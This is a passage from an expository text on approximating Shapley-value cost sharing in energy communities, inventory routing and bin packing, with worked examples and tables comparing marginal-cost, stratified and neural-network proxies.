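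A turbine of fixed size would change this. Cremers and colleagues mention more than 300 energy communities in Scotland that formed around a shared asset, typically a wind turbine. Suppose 180 small and 20 large households share a turbine that costs £20,000 a year however many use it. Apart from the turbine, a small household adds £100 to any coalition's cost and a large one adds £500, so the total is £48,000.

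| | Small household | Large household |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | £200 | £600 |
| Marginal contribution, before scaling | £100 | £500 |
| Marginal contribution, after scaling | £171 | £857 |
| Stratified expected value | £200 | £600 |

The turbine costs the same if any one household leaves, so the marginal contribution method recovers that cost only by scaling up the other charges. This overcharges large households by 43 per cent. The errors would be the same in a community ten times as large with a turbine ten times as expensive. The stratified expected value is exact because it includes the case in which the household joins first and pays for the whole turbine. The alternative cost avoided method is also exact here.

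The household types also favour the proxies because each type averages the demand of many households. Averaging removes the short peaks from showers and ovens, so a real community is more varied than one with two or four types. However, the test communities overrepresented night owls, who had the largest errors. Night owls made up 10 per cent of these communities but only about 1 per cent of the London households.

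Even an exact Shapley value may not keep an energy community together. Safdarian, Astero and colleagues proved in *Coalitional Game Theory based Value Sharing in Energy Communities* that the core is never empty in their model, but they gave an example in which dividing the gains by the Shapley value does not guarantee stability.

*Fair investment strategies in large energy communities* proposes a "Nested Shapley value" for communities with blocks of flats. In general, nesting means dividing the total among groups, then dividing each group's share among its members. For ten buildings with ten flats each, this would take about 11,000 coalition values instead of $2^{100}$. The result can differ from the ordinary Shapley value because it leaves out coalitions that combine some flats from one building with some from another. In the case study, the method encouraged residents to invest jointly,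 but this doesn't show how close its results are to the ordinary Shapley value.

### Deliveries that keep customers in stock

In inventory routing, the supplier monitors its customers' stocks and decides when and how much to deliver. The cost comes from a schedule of deliveries rather than a single tour. Ozener (2008), in *Collaboration in transportation*, argues that simple allocation rules miss the savings from customers' locations, usage rates and storage capacities, so prices based on these rules do not reflect what a customer costs to serve.

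A customer's storage capacity can affect how much distance it adds to the delivery route. In a small example, customers A and B are next door to each other, 50 km from the depot, and each uses 10 units a day. A can store enough for two days and B enough for four, and the truck carries 40 units. Over four days, A alone needs two trips (200 km) and B alone needs one (100 km). Together they need two trips, each delivering 20 units to each customer, so serving B adds no distance to the 200 km needed for A alone.

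| Rule | A pays for | B pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 150 km | 50 km |
| Depot distance | 100 km | 100 km |
| Volume delivered | 100 km | 100 km |
| Marginal cost to the full group, scaled | 200 km | 0 km |

Customer A costs more to serve because its storage is small, so the truck has to come twice as often. Neither distance nor volume reflects this. The Shapley value follows the runway formula, so both customers share the cost of the first trip and A pays for the second.

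There is no such formula for many customers in different places, and each coalition needs its own schedule. According to Gückel and Fontaine, Özener and colleagues approximated the Shapley value for this problem by sampling random subsets of customers. Each schedule must set both delivery days and routes, so an estimator that needs thousands of coalitions may be too slow here even if it is practical for tours.

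### Items that need a new bin or fit into an old one

In bin packing, the cost is the number of bins needed to hold a set of items. Adding an item to a coalition requires either no new bin or one, so the item's Shapley value is the probability that it requires a new bin when the items arrive in random order.

Suppose three items of sizes 6, 6 and 4 must be packed into bins that hold 10 units each, which takes two bins. The small item fits beside either large one, so it adds a bin only if it comes first, and its Shapley value is 1/3. Each large item has a Shapley value of 5/6. Splitting the cost by size assigns the small item 1/2, which is 50 per cent more than its Shapley value. Using each item's marginal cost to the full group assigns the small item nothing, because the two large ones need two bins anyway.

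Unlike in delivery games on a plane, a small change in the input can also make the Shapley value jump. If the small item grows from 4 to 5 units, it no longer fits beside a large one, and its charge rises from 1/3 of a bin to a whole bin.

Gückel and Fontaine nevertheless found that their fitted models worked well on this problem. Each item had a weight and a size between 1 and 10, and each bin had a limit between 17 and 25 for both. They generated 3,000 instances for each number of items from 7 to 15 and trained the models on exact Shapley values. One feature was the number of item combinations that include the given item and fit into one bin. This count changes when an item becomes too large to fit beside another, so it can indicate where a jump occurs.

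The neural network had a mean percentage error of 3.3 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for splitting the cost equally by weight and by size. The table compares these errors with the network's error on single-truck routes.

| Items or customers | Bins: weight and size | Bins: neural network | Routes: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 21.2% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 21.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% |

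The network's error doubles over this range on routes but shows no clear trend in bin packing. One likely reason is that an item's charge depends on its own dimensions and the general mix of the other items, which a few statistics can describe however many items there are. A stop's charge depends on where every other stop is, and a fixed list of features leaves out more of this as stops are added. The nearest-neighbours model, which relies on similar training examples, has an error of 19 per cent on routes but only 5 per cent in bin packing, which is consistent with this explanation.

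The worst errors grew somewhat with the number of items, although the averages do not show this. The network's largest error per instance averaged 6.9 per cent with 7 items and 9.7 per cent with 15, with nearly all of the increase occurring by 9 items. For the split by weight and size, the average largest error rose from 56 to 69 per cent.

That split was also the only benchmark. Random sampling would have been a stronger one. If an item's Shapley value is 0.3 bins, its marginal cost has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.46$, so an average over 150 random orders would typically be off by about 10 per cent, which is still well above the network's error.

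### Which features of the cost matter

The stratified expected value works for energy communities because electricity demands can be averaged. A company cannot use it to share the cost of a delivery route, because the average of several locations does not reflect the cost of reaching them. If one stop is 100 km north of the depot and another is 100 km south, their average position is at the depot, where a delivery costs nothing.

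The accuracy of rules based on marginal cost depends largely on how much of the bill the marginal costs recover before scaling. They recover nearly all of it when the equipment grows with the group, 58 per cent in the example with the fixed turbine, 44 per cent in the square with three stops, and nothing when every address has two customers. A company can calculate this percentage without a reference value, and a low one means that scaling will determine much of each charge. Even a high percentage doesn't guarantee accurate charges, though. In the example with three items, the marginal costs recover the full cost of the two bins, yet the small item is charged nothing.

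That failure and some of the errors on routes with several trucks come from capacity limits. When a cost has such a limit, a proxy needs information about which participants fit together, and size, weight or distance alone does not provide it.

A proxy may be unnecessary when many participants are identical. A warehouse that packs 200 boxes in three standard sizes, with 100, 60 and 40 of each, has only 101 × 61 × 41 = 252,601 different combinations to cost. It could calculate the exact Shapley value of every box if each packing problem is quick to solve. This seldom works for delivery routes, because two stops are usually interchangeable only if they share an address.
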